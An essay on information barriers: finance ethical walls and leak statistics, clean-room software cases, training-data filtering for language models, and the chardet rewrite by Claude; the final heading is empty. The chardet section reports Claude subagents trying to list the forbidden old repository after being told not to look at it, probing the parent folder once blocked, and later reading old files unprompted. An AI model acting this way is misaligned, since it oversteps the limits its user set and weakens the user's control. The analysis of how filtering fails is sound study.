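# Can knowledge be walled off? Evidence from clean rooms, ethical walls, unread manuscripts and filtered training data

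## What does it mean to wall off knowledge, and how is a leak counted?

An information barrier is an arrangement meant to keep specified knowledge from a specified person, team or model. Banks use them so that staff who advise on a takeover do not tip off staff who trade shares. A law firm sets up an *ethical wall*, a set of rules and access controls, when one client's confidences would help another client's case. Prosecutors use a *filter team* of outside officials to remove legally privileged papers from seized files before the investigators read the rest. Software companies have rebuilt rivals' products in a *clean room*, where the programmers writing the new code have never seen the rival's code. AI developers now try something similar by removing chosen documents from a model's training text.

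A *leak* occurs when guarded knowledge reaches the side that was not meant to have it, by any route. *Exposure* is contact with the guarded material, whether or not anyone uses it. A trader who glimpses a merger file but never trades on it has been exposed, and usually nobody will find out.

### The parts of a barrier

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, defines a wall in *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, part of its rulebook, as an arrangement by which one part of a business withholds what it knows from the people another part serves. ("Chinese wall" is the older name for these arrangements.) A wall therefore has three elements: the guarded knowledge, a side that holds it and a side that must not have it. According to the explanatory notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, firms build walls from procedures, systems, management and physical separation.

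Real barriers nearly always have two further parts. The first is a permitted channel, since the two sides usually have some reason to communicate. In a clean room the channel is a written specification. In a bank it is the "wall crossing", in which the compliance department gives its approval before anyone shares a secret with a named employee on the trading side. The second part is a record of who saw what and when, such as key-card logs, lists of restricted shares and notes of each crossing.

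Guarded knowledge is hard to define, and if the definition is too narrow, secrets can get out even when everyone follows it. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020), a seminar outline for securities lawyers, describes a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against Deutsche Bank in 2016. The bank barred its analysts from sharing "research in process" with customers, but its definition covered a report only once the analyst "has definitely decided to publish" and had a developed thesis. Analysts could therefore comply and still pass on new ideas while they were drafting. The SEC believed that these ideas could move the market even without the conclusion.

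### Four routes in

In a school exam, for example, the teacher knows the questions, the pupils must not know them, and the channel between teacher and pupils is a revision guide that lists the topics.

In the simplest failure, guarded material passes through the channel, as when the teacher, short of practice questions, pastes a real one into the guide. Barrack and colleagues also describe a similar failure at the brokerage Mizuho. Before the market opened, one trading desk sent another the size and price limit of orders from companies buying back their own shares. The receiving desk had almost no part in executing those orders, and its traders passed the details on to other customers.

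Or someone on the clean side was exposed before the barrier went up. A pupil repeating the year sat the same paper last spring, and no amount of care with this year's guide will help. Songwriters have a version of this problem. A composer may reproduce a hit heard years earlier and sincerely believe the tune is new. American judges call this "subconscious copying", and as the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* notes, plaintiffs often argue it when the earlier song was widely distributed. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western United States, and this is one of its model instructions for juries.)

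Sometimes people work out the knowledge from what the barrier let through. If an exam guide lists nine topics and past papers have covered eight, pupils can guess that the ninth will come up and revise it. Financial analysts do the same when they guess from public accounts which company will be bought next. Nobody has broken a rule, so stricter enforcement doesn't help. The only remedy is to let less through, which makes the channel less useful.

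Finally, the knowledge can arrive later from another source. A student might learn what is on an exam when a cousin who took it that morning at a different school calls at lunch. At Wells Fargo, a broker learned of the coming takeover of Burger King from a customer who had money in the private equity firm that was buying it. The broker made $175,000 by trading on the news and tipped off others. Barrack and colleagues doubt that any barrier inside the firm could have stopped this, since the information never passed through the part of the bank behind the walls.

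### Why leak rates are hard to state

A leak rate is the number of barriers that leaked divided by the total number in place. Finance has unusually good data on how many leaked, but even there the count is uncertain.

The nearest thing to a public count of leaks is the percentage of takeovers in which the target's share price moved abnormally before the announcement, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calculates each year. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports 41.1% for 2025, compared with a five-year average of 33.74%.

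Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024) explain in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* how the FCA identifies suspicious takeovers. It adds up the share's abnormal returns (its actual returns minus its usual ones) over the 48 hours before the announcement, stopping five minutes before the news. It then calculates that total's percentile among the totals for other 48-hour stretches in a 60-day period ending 11 days earlier. It does the same for 500 randomly chosen stocks over the same two days. The takeover counts as suspicious if its percentile is in the top tenth of the whole group. The comparison with other stocks is meant to prevent a general market panic from being mistaken for a leak.

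However, even in a market with no leaks, about one takeover in ten should land in the top tenth by chance, so 41.1% cannot be read as the share of deals that leaked. The FCA's previous method also used the 90th percentile as its threshold. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* gives that method's figure for 2021 as 8%, about what chance alone would produce.

The figure also depends a good deal on the method. For 2022, the previous method gave 25% and the current one gives 35.3%, mainly because the current one includes trading on the day of the announcement, according to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2023/24*. The samples are also small. Rahimi and colleagues had about 65 usable takeovers a year, so if seven more of them had looked suspicious, the figure would have risen by over ten points.

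Some of the price moves have nothing to do with a breached wall. The FCA warns that analysts or journalists may have guessed the target correctly. City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press* also reports that 42 of 110 deals between April 2024 and May 2025 reached the newspapers early. A trader who buys after reading the paper has no inside source, although the paper may well have had one. Counting price moves also misses leaks that nobody trades on, or that someone trades on too quietly to move the price.

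Court cases are a skewed sample, even though each one comes with names, dates and evidence. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, collected 453 prosecuted American cases from 1996 to 2016 and explained why studying them directly can mislead. If regulators tend to notice trades that follow a sharp run-up in price, then prosecuted insider trading will appear to cause sharp run-ups, even if most insider trading barely moves the price. Ordinary statistical corrections for a biased sample require researchers to see who is missing, as they can when people don't return a survey, but here they can't see the missing cases.

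They address this by jointly estimating how likely insider trading is in a given deal and how likely regulators are to catch it if it occurs. They estimate that insider trading occurs in one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements, with about a 15% chance of detection and prosecution. Katselas and Osborne (2025), in *Insider trading footprints*, applied the same type of model to Australia and estimated that 17.79% of merger announcements involved insider trading, of which regulators detected 29.59%. The two prevalence estimates for mergers are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on assumptions about unobserved behaviour.

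Even a perfect count of leaky deals would not give the leak rate of individual walls, because a merger passes through several banks, law firms and boardrooms, each with its own wall. If a deal has ten walls that leak independently, each needs to fail only about 2% of the time for one deal in five to leak. With two walls, each would have to fail more than 10% of the time. Patel and Putniņš found that insider trading was more likely when more financial advisers worked on a deal, which is consistent with this reasoning, but nobody publishes the number of walls around each deal.

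Firms also don't reliably record when walls held. The SEC (2012) reported that its examiners found a "significant amount of informal, undocumented interaction" at brokerage firms between staff with inside information and staff who could profit from it. Wells Fargo's compliance staff reviewed trades made just before big announcements but kept no record of reviews that found nothing, so those cases are missing from the denominator of any leak rate.

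### Staying out, and showing that it stayed out

The missing files also left Wells Fargo with no evidence that it had been carrying out its own checks. Whether knowledge stayed out is a separate question from whether anyone can show that it did. A wall may work without leaving any proof, and someone may pass on a secret in a corridor even when the paperwork is in order.

The law sometimes presumes that a wall has worked. The FCA rules treat people on the far side of a wall as not knowing whatever it kept from them, as long as the firm takes reasonable steps to keep the arrangement effective and monitored. This presumption settles who is liable, but it is not evidence of what anyone at the firm actually knew.

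Copyright law has had to develop a procedure for dealing with the same gap. In the US Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), Justice O'Connor imagined two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other. Both hold a copyright, because *independent creation*, making a similar work without copying, is lawful. A reader could not tell from the poems alone whether one poet had copied the other.

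Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts rely on circumstantial evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a plaintiff can prove copying by showing that the defendant had *access* to the earlier work and that the two works are substantially similar. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work, not just a bare possibility. A plaintiff can establish it by showing a chain of events linking the work to the defendant, such as both parties' dealings with the same publisher, or by showing that the work was widely distributed. If the works are so strikingly similar that coincidence is implausible, the similarity can replace evidence of access. Once the plaintiff has shown access and substantial similarity, the court presumes copying, which the defendant may rebut by proving independent creation.

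That last step can succeed even after exposure. In a 1971 dispute over jewelled pins, which the Ninth Circuit cites in its commentary, the defendants had seen the plaintiff's pin and theirs plainly resembled it. The trial court still found that they had designed their own, and the appeals court let the finding stand. But winning this way is hard. Arguing that there was no access is much easier, and that is the main attraction of a clean room.

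Proving a leak can be comparatively simple. Feist, a publisher of regional telephone directories, had taken listings from a small company called Rural without permission. It hired staff to check the 4,935 entries it wanted to use. Even so, 1,309 listings in the finished book were identical to Rural's, including four for subscribers Rural had invented to detect copying. Feist could not have collected those four independently, because the subscribers did not exist. Their absence would have proved far less, since a more careful copier would have removed them.

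Feist still won, because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts. Copyright protects *expression*, the particular words or images an author chose, and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. The US Code's *Subject matter of copyright* also excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures may be under copyright while the method of cooking the dish is not.

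This limits how far the copyright record applies to AI. A clean room deliberately passes on every useful idea and holds back only the wording, and in law that is a complete success. A developer who removes documents about nerve agents wants to keep the model from learning how to make the agents, however the method is worded.

### How a language model comes by its knowledge

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets its knowledge in three ways. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Facts and skills end up in the weights as a by-product, and there is no list of them. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of text, often to make it follow instructions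 or handle a specialist job. *Context* is the text supplied to the model while it answers, such as the user's question, an attached file or web search results. Context does not change the weights.

*Data filtering*, the removal of chosen text before training, protects only the training stages it covers. The remaining text still reaches the model, and the filtered knowledge can leak in by any of four routes. The filter may miss a document. A developer may start from an older model that was already trained on the material. The model may infer the answer from chemistry textbooks that stayed in the training data, or a user may paste the missing paper into the context.

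Developers want to keep some knowledge out of models because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the answers. Users have found ways to get those answers through prompting or, where the weights are public, to train the refusals away. A model that had never learned how to make a pathogen deadlier would contain much less dangerous information for them to extract.

Filtering has an advantage over a wall between people because a developer can, in principle, train a second model and compare the two. Cohen builds a formal definition of copyright protection on this idea. The clean room is an imagined model trained on the same data with a copyrighted work and everything derived from it removed. A training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every user whose chance of copying with the clean-room model is at most β has a chance of at most κ with the real one. For instance, if β is one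 in a million and κ is one in a thousand, a user who would almost never copy by coincidence would seldom copy through the real model either. This standard is hard to meet because the developer has to know which documents derive from which, including through translation, adaptation and unmarked quotation. Cohen accepts that preparing enough data this way is unrealistic for pretraining a large general-purpose model.

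## How does a clean room work, and what do the court records show?

In a clean room, one team studies the original and writes a specification for programmers who have not seen it. The best-known early products of this method are clones of the IBM PC's BIOS, the small built-in program that starts the machine and passes requests between software and hardware. A rival computer could run programs written for the PC only if its BIOS behaved like IBM's. IBM accused several manufacturers of copying its code outright, and three of them (Corona Data Systems, Eagle Computer and Handwell) had to write new versions. Compaq and Columbia Data Products used clean rooms instead. In July 1984 the software company Phoenix Technologies announced its own clean-room BIOS, which it licensed to makers of PC clones.

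### The procedure

The company first has to find programmers who have not seen the original. Phoenix publicly stressed that the author of its BIOS had previously programmed a Texas Instruments chip and had never worked with Intel processors, the kind inside the PC. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), written by a group of trade-secret lawyers, suggests giving candidates a questionnaire about their past work. Experience with industry-standard technology is welcome because it helps explain how the team could have developed the product without copying, but experience with the rival's own technology is a reason to keep someone out. The company's lawyers may need screening too, since one who negotiated a failed merger may have read the other side's secrets.

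Meanwhile the study team, which lawyers call the "dirty team", takes the original apart. Phoenix's engineers worked through IBM's code, about eight kilobytes, and described everything it did without quoting any of it. For example, a specification might explain that when a program asks for the next keystroke, the BIOS waits for the user to press a key and then returns that key's code, but leave out the instructions IBM's programmers wrote to do this. Keeping those instructions out gets harder as the description gets more exact, and a BIOS needs a very exact one because existing programs rely on its quirks. One safeguard the Sedona Conference mentions is to tie every requirement to public information or to something the company had already documented. A judge can then check where each requirement came from.

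A monitor, often a lawyer, reads the specification before the clean team gets it. IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) describes how the monitor marks any guarded material and sends the draft back to the study team, which revises it until the monitor finds nothing more to mark. It is not obvious who should be the monitor, because an engineer from inside the company will recognise a borrowed technique but has an interest in seeing the product finished, while an outsider without that interest may not know the technology well enough to notice. In some court-ordered clean rooms, a magistrate judge has been the monitor.

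The clean team then writes the new program. No specification covers everything, so the team will have questions, and each answer could pass on guarded material. The questions and answers therefore go through the monitor as well. The Sedona Conference's sample rules also provide for separate network folders and key-card doors, and forbid following a colleague through a door on the same card.

Everyone keeps a log of what the clean team read, which products it bought to take apart (with receipts), who joined or left and when, and each message that crossed between the teams. The rules are designed so that any violation "would almost certainly be noticed and recorded". If one occurs, the company can quarantine the documents or remove the exposed programmer. In a bad case, it may have to scrap the work and start again with new people.

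Finally, someone compares the new code with the original. The monitor can do this, having access to both.

A rigorous clean room takes two teams and months or years of engineering, according to the law firm Reed Smith, although AI coding tools have recently made rewrites far cheaper. The Sedona Conference warns that even a company that follows all of the Conference's recommendations can have a clean room that fails.

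### What resemblance proves

In the first US trial where a court accepted a clean-room argument, the clean room had not been used to make the product. NEC sold processors compatible with Intel's 8086 and 8088, and Intel alleged that NEC had copied its microcode, the tiny instructions inside a chip that carry out the larger ones programmers write. NEC had not kept its designers strictly apart from Intel's code, and its early internal drafts had followed that code too closely.

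For the trial, NEC had an independent engineer write new microcode from the hardware and the specifications, without either company's microcode. When the hearings ended, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that NEC called the engineer's code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Judge William Gray ruled in February 1989 that Intel had failed to prove infringement. He concluded that similarities in certain routines came from the demands of compatibility, which left programmers little choice.

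Gray also ruled that copyright covers microcode, which Intel described as the broader victory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. But Tech Monitor reported that Intel had forfeited its own copyrights in the two chips by letting copies go out without a copyright notice, so it gained less from the ruling than it might have.

NEC's engineer served as a control. A judge comparing two programs needs to know how similar they would have been without copying, and usually has to guess. Gray had an example to go by, but only one, and another engineer might have made different choices. The experiment also worked because the task was so narrow. Two people told to make the same chip run the same programs will often write the same few instructions, so a match is much weaker evidence that either saw the other's work than it would be if they had written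 the same novel.

### Prior exposure

In the other leading cases, the trouble usually began with a new employee. Claude Arney, a programmer at Computer Associates, helped develop ADAPTER, a component that let one program run on several IBM operating systems. In January 1984 he moved to a competitor, Altai, and took copies of ADAPTER's source code, in breach of agreements he had signed. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and customers normally get only the version that machines read. Arney persuaded his friend James Williams, later Altai's president, that Altai should build a similar component, without mentioning where he had got the idea.

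Arney wrote the new component, OSCAR, in four months, and about 30% of its code came from ADAPTER. After the trial, Judge Pratt (1991) found in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* that nobody else at Altai knew about the ADAPTER code until Computer Associates sued in August 1988. Altai admitted that this version infringed, and the court awarded Computer Associates $364,444.

Once he learned of the copying, Williams took legal advice and set up what amounted to a clean room. He had the ADAPTER code locked away, kept Arney off the project, and assigned the rewrite to eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR. They could not look at the old version or talk to Arney. They worked from short descriptions of the services the program needed from the operating system, which Williams prepared mainly from an older Altai product. They finished in mid-November 1988. (The appeals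 opinion puts this a year later, but Altai had delivered the new version to all its customers by July 1989.)

Williams was the weak point in this arrangement. He had gone through OSCAR with Arney to find out which parts needed replacing, and Arney consulted the ADAPTER code as they went. Williams never looked at that code himself, but he then wrote the descriptions for the clean programmers. Computer Associates argued that his talks with Arney had given him access to the code.

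Pratt called the point difficult and declined to decide it. He assumed that Altai had access, found that its staff had acted in good faith and had not used the code, and then considered whether the new program was substantially similar to ADAPTER.

On appeal, Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, made the same assumption and set out a method of comparison that judges adopted in later software cases. The court breaks the original program down into levels, from individual lines of code up to its general purpose. At each level it removes whatever copyright does not protect: ideas, features required for efficiency or compatibility, and public-domain material. It compares only what is left with the accused program. None of ADAPTER's source code remained in the new OSCAR, so Computer Associates pointed to similarities in the program's structure and in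 the list of services it requested from the operating system. The appeals court agreed with Pratt that these did not infringe.

Altai therefore won on its rewrite without any finding that the wall had worked. Another judge took much the same approach in *Nordstrom Consulting v. M & S Technologies* (2008), which the Sedona Conference cites. The plaintiffs complained that people who knew the old source code had contaminated the clean room. The judge said that even if they could show this, they would still have to prove that the new software was substantially similar to the old.

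The idea of having a component like ADAPTER did survive the rewrite. Arney had brought it with him, and the eight clean programmers built such a component again, which copyright law allows. The barrier had failed in 1984 to keep the idea itself from reaching Altai, and the rewrite did not fix that.

A rule against bringing old code to a new job offers little protection on its own. Quest Software had such a rule when it hired five people who had worked on a database tool at Platinum, which Computer Associates was buying. Quest gave them similar jobs on a competing product. Judge Moran (2004), in *Computer Associates International v. Quest Software, Inc*, cited evidence that three of the five had brought the tool's source code with them. Forensic records showed that the defendants had opened it repeatedly while writing Quest's program. Computer Associates' expert estimated that 2,626 of the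 2,791 lines in one part of the old program had reappeared in the new one.

Arney and Quest's developers had the original in front of them as they worked. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about copying from files, but very little about what an honest programmer reproduces from memory.

*Oracle v. Google* comes a little closer to that question. Google had described Android's Java libraries as a clean-room version of Sun Microsystems software, which Oracle later bought. One of the programmers, Joshua Bloch, had previously worked at Sun, where he wrote rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks whether the limits given for sorting a list make sense. The same nine lines appeared in sorting code that Bloch later contributed to Android. The trial judge, William Alsup, concluded in 2012 that the copying was innocent and of no practical importance, but still infringement.

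Android also contained eight test files that someone had made by decompiling Sun's programs, or converting the finished software back into readable source code. The files never shipped on a phone. A screening questionnaire would not have prevented them, because someone worked from Sun's software instead of from the specification the method called for.

### Through the permitted channel

None of these opinions contains a finding that a written specification carried protected code into a clean room. That is only weak evidence that it seldom happens, because a protected method restated in plain English would look much like any other requirement, and the clean team would have no reason to suspect it. Williams's descriptions are the closest example, and Pratt avoided ruling on them.

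Quest's case shows that messages to a clean team can cause legal trouble even if they contain no protected code. After Computer Associates complained, Quest set up a clean room to rewrite its parser, the part of the program that breaks database commands into pieces. Quest's trial lawyer, who had access to Computer Associates' source code because the lawsuit required him to see it, exchanged messages with the clean team. Moran wrote that he had no reason to believe the lawyer had contaminated anything, but he upheld an order that Quest hand over the emails and transcribed phone messages the lawyer had sent the team, which would normally have been confidential. By relying on the clean room as a defence, Quest had implicitly vouched for the team's isolation, so Computer Associates was entitled to inspect the messages.

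The rewrite did not prevent an injunction against Quest either. It covered only the parser, and the new version was not yet on sale. The rewrite had also taken about a year, which Moran treated as support for the claim that the parser was very hard to write without the old code.

Hiring another company to do the work does not guarantee separation. In *uPI Semiconductor v. International Trade Commission* (2014), uPI had hired outside firms to draw new circuit layouts and schematics for products under suspicion. According to the Sedona Conference's summary of the case, this was not a proper clean room, given the evidence of contamination.

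### Deliberate cheating

*Atari v. Nintendo* often comes up in discussions of clean rooms, although the appeals opinion describes no separate clean team. The barrier that failed was the US Copyright Office's restrictions on access to code deposited there.

Nintendo's game console contained a chip that stopped a cartridge from running unless a matching chip in the cartridge sent the right signal. The program on these chips was called 10NES. Atari wanted to sell games without accepting Nintendo's licence terms, so in 1986 its analysts began trying to work out the signal. They first monitored the signals between the two chips. When that failed, they dissolved the chips layer by layer and examined the code under a microscope, but they still could not decipher enough of it to reproduce the signal.

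Nintendo had registered the program with the Copyright Office, which keeps copies of registered works and releases them only under strict conditions, such as for use in a lawsuit. In early 1988 Atari's lawyer applied for a copy, stating that Atari was defending an infringement case. According to Judge Rader (1992), in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, no such case existed. Atari filed the first lawsuit between the companies that December. The U.S. Copyright Office also states in its summary that Atari obtained the code by submitting false information. Atari's analysts used the copy to correct mistakes in what they had read from the chips, and Atari then wrote its own unlocking program, Rabbit.

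Rabbit was written in a different programming language and ran on a different, faster processor, so its individual instructions did not match Nintendo's. Features that Rabbit did not need revealed the copying. Nintendo's cartridge chip shut down if it received a faulty message from the console, and Rabbit did the same, although this did not help it unlock the console. Rabbit also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its cartridge program in 1987. The courts rejected Atari's argument that it might need these features to stay compatible with future consoles.

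Rader's court upheld a preliminary injunction, finding that Nintendo was likely to win. It also held that dissolving a chip to understand how its program works is lawful, as long as the copying goes no further than necessary. Atari's microscope work would have been fair use if the Copyright Office copy had not tainted it.

Similar evidence appeared in *Cadence v. Avant!*, a dispute between two makers of chip-design software. Former Cadence employees had founded Avant!, and in 1995 a Cadence engineer noticed a bug in Avant!'s product that resembled one he had accidentally put into Cadence's code years earlier. Criminal charges followed. In 2001 Avant! pleaded no contest, and the court ordered it to pay Cadence about $195 million in restitution. The case involved stolen code, and it is relevant here mainly because the similar bug brought the theft to light.

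Quest's program contained fifteen lines of comments that exactly matched the older program's. Comments are notes that programmers leave for each other and that computers ignore. Matching comments, bugs and unused instructions can reveal copying, as the invented subscribers in Rural's telephone directory did. Coincidence cannot easily explain them, because the task doesn't require them. Their absence proves little, because someone who takes only a method may not reproduce any of them. Courts are therefore much better at catching people who copied text carelessly than people who learned something from it.

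### Why the cases give no failure rate

Six of these projects had, or were claimed to have, some form of clean-room separation: NEC's courtroom exercise, Altai's rewrite, Quest's new parser, the software in *Nordstrom*, uPI's redesign and Android. Guarded material turned up in the last two. These cases do not establish a failure rate of one in three.

A clean room that works often prevents a lawsuit, as in the early BIOS projects, and then there is no judgment to count. Nobody knows how many other companies have run clean rooms without attracting a rival's attention, and companies have little reason to announce them. Other disputes are missing from the count because they were settled before a judgment.

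Court records also miss some failures, because a rival's source code is normally secret. Computer Associates took more than four years to discover what Arney had done, and it learned the details of Quest's copying from an unsigned letter. Without an informant or an obvious bug, the owner of the original code may never have grounds to sue.

The clean rooms that reach court are also unusual. Altai and Quest set theirs up after accusations of copying, and NEC arranged its exercise for the trial. People who expect a judge to read their logs probably behave more carefully than people on an ordinary project. But the developers at Altai and Quest were replacing code that their companies already had, so they could be exposed to guarded material in more ways than developers at a company starting fresh.

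Counting verdicts would not measure how often clean rooms keep knowledge out. Altai won even though the court assumed access, and a clean team that saw everything but wrote something quite different would also win. Arney's copying in OSCAR and Atari's Rabbit do not count as clean-room failures, because neither company was running a clean room at the time.

### What a clean room leaves uncovered

Anyone may take the ideas that a clean room passes along. Rader wrote in his opinion that an author cannot gain the equivalent of a patent by putting an idea into a form nobody can read and then suing those who try to understand it. An owner who wants to protect a method needs a patent.

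Patents are the main gap in the protection a clean room gives the company using it. A patent covers the method itself, so someone who reinvents the method independently still infringes. NEC held a licence to Intel's patents on the 8086, so its case could be decided on copying alone.

Reed Smith notes that a company whose rewrite avoids copyright liability can still be liable if it improperly obtained trade secrets along the way. Altai still faced a trade-secret claim after its victory. The appeals court had at first agreed that federal copyright law ruled out Computer Associates' claim, but its amended opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook, sent the claim back to the trial court.

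A clean room built to protect trade secrets has to hold back more information than one built for copyright, because a secret can be a method or a recipe. In the Sedona Conference's sample rules, the guarded information is a competitor's chemical combinations for making jet fuel burn better. The specification for that project could not describe how the competitor's fuel works, even in new words. But if the clean team works out the same combination by itself, it has done nothing wrong and the company may sell the fuel. AI developers who filter training data are attempting something closer to this than to a copyright clean room, except that they can't allow a model to work out the missing information by itself.

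## Can a model that has already read the code work in a clean room?

A clean room needs programmers who have not seen the original, and a coding model seldom qualifies if the original is open source. Their developers train these models on enormous amounts of public code, usually without publishing a list of it. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a widely used Python library, replaced the whole program with one written by Anthropic's model Claude. He later published transcripts of the sessions, so we know more about this barrier than about the barrier in any clean room case that reached court.

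### The chardet rewrite

Chardet guesses a text's encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into characters. A wrong guess can turn "é" into "Ã©". Mark Pilgrim adapted the library from Mozilla code and released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a *copyleft* licence. Anyone may change the code and pass it on, but only under the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Blanchard complained in 2021 that he had no way to change the licence.

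On 3 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows code to be reused in almost anything, including closed commercial products. Pilgrim objected the next day. In *Can coding agents relicense open source*, Willison (2026) quotes his complaint that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the licensed code, so calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference. Pilgrim added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard conceded that the separation a clean room requires "did not exist here", but argued that separation is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could measure the result directly.

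In a later post, *Everything Claude Saw* (2026), Blanchard describes the five days of work. He wrote the requirements and a design, opened an empty repository, and told Claude not to use LGPL code or look at the existing chardet code. He calls this an approximation of a clean room. Blanchard wrote the specification and Claude wrote the program, but both already knew the original. Blanchard had worked on it for over a decade, and he used Claude partly because any code he wrote himself might have followed old habits.

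### The access log

On the first day, 25 February, one of Claude's subagents (helpers that the main model starts for side tasks) tried to list every file in Blanchard's local copy of the old chardet. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted the session. The subagent then tried to list the folder above it, and he blocked that too. The attempts stopped once he moved the new project to a folder well away from the old one.

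Other files did get through. Blanchard's log lists these:

| Date | Old files Claude read | Who started it | What Claude took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Feb | charsets.py | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 Feb | create_language_model.py and languages.py | Blanchard | Lists matching encodings to languages, and character substitutions |
| 26 Feb | \_\_init\_\_.py, from two old versions | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a speed comparison | Parameter names and types |
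| 27 Feb | universaldetector.py and \_\_init\_\_.py | Subagents, unprompted | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names, default settings |

The last entry is the serious one, because all 567 lines of universaldetector.py were in the context while Claude wrote code. Blanchard points out that git blame, a command that credits each line to whoever last changed it, attributes 510 of those lines to him and only 32 to Pilgrim. But he accepts that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla. The file can't have shaped the detection engine, which he had finished and saved two days earlier, but it could have shaped the compatibility layer that Claude was working on. According to the log, none of the old files that did the core detection work entered the context.

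In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said he had started with "no access to the old source tree". Willison noticed within a day or so that the published plan called for Claude to look at charsets.py. The later post is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary mentions three sessions in which subagents read old code against instructions, while the log shows reads in five sessions, three of them on Blanchard's orders. I see no sign of bad faith, since he published the evidence himself, but his first account left most of this out even though he had supervised the work.

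An agent's transcript shows each file it opened, whereas a human programmer can glance at an old file at home and leave no record. This makes the transcript better evidence than a key-card log, at least for what the model read in its context.

### Exposure in training and exposure in context

No transcript shows what Claude learned in training. To find out, Blanchard had it describe chardet's design from memory, without web searches or outside commands. Claude explained how the library checks whether a sequence of bytes is valid in each encoding, including the two tables it uses, and how it uses character frequencies to break ties.

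Compared with version 5.2.0, it also got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several components and gave the wrong formula for confidence in one common encoding. It gave names such as ME_ONE to intermediate states that are only numbers in the real code. So Claude had learned the design well but could not reproduce the code on this attempt. A different prompt might still have drawn out exact lines.

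A model can easily copy text in its context because the exact words are available while it writes. Training on a file makes only small changes to the weights, mixed with the effects of millions of other files, and the model usually reconstructs the gist, though there are exceptions. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) recounts how the programmer Armin Ronacher got GitHub Copilot to reproduce a famous function from the game *Quake* in 2021, including its comments.

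A given line is therefore less likely to come from training than from context. But while a developer can keep a file out of the context by moving a folder, the developer has no comparable way to undo training. Telling the model not to copy may not help much either. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Colombo and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 70,000 Java methods modelled on copyleft code. An explicit request to avoid copying had no reliable effect. The paper also cites another team's finding that models can reproduce the logic of training code in different words, which text comparison does not detect.

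Remembering only the gist is fairly safe under copyright law, but it could defeat a filter meant to keep out a dangerous method.

### What the similarity scores show

Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout and looks for matching runs of syntax. It found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, and a maximum of 1.30%. (His first reply to Pilgrim gave the maximum as 1.29%.) The three matches totalled 47 tokens and consisted of import statements, routine command-line code and a coincidental match between two lists. Most earlier releases had scored above 80% against the previous release.

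The average can be misleading. It fell to 3.3% between versions 5.2 and 6 because Blanchard had added a lot of new material, even though the detection code did not change and the maximum stayed at 80%.

He also used git blame to count surviving lines. It attributes all 7,188 lines of version 1.0 to Pilgrim, and 1,207 lines of version 6. It attributes none of version 7's 3,931 lines to Pilgrim, even with the setting that searches hardest for lines copied from other files. This rules out wholesale copying of Pilgrim's lines, but a reworded line would count as new.

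The log helps show which similarities to examine more closely. A third tool, Copydetect, found 10% similarity between universaldetector.py, the file the subagents had read in full, and its replacement. Part of the overlap is the set of commands that Blanchard deliberately kept so that other programs would still work. The rest includes a table of equivalent encodings, and the log lists a table of that kind among what the subagents took from the file. Blanchard says any encoding library would need those facts. That is a reasonable defence under copyright law, but the table probably came from the old code.

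To test what a low similarity score proves, Moumoula and colleagues had coding agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects with the original open in the workspace, the opposite of a clean room. When the prompt asked for a new architecture, 42 of 54 rewrites scored below 25% on JPlag. Twenty-two of the rewrites scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest score between unrelated projects. Scores could also vary widely between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote one project three times and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%, so anyone who wants a low score can run the agent a few times and publish the lowest-scoring rewrite.

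Chardet's maximum is lower than the score of any rewrite in the experiment, the lowest of which was 1.8%. This comparison adds little, because unrelated programs also score that low. Chardet's score is consistent with either an independent program or one written with the original at hand.

The researchers also looked for subtler traces, such as distinctive constants and the outside libraries a program uses. The rewrites kept roughly half of these, but so did programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks without copying. This comparison is weaker because there was only one such program per project and the researcher who wrote it had read the originals. Only the session records showed that the agents had access to the originals.

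### Who is right about chardet?

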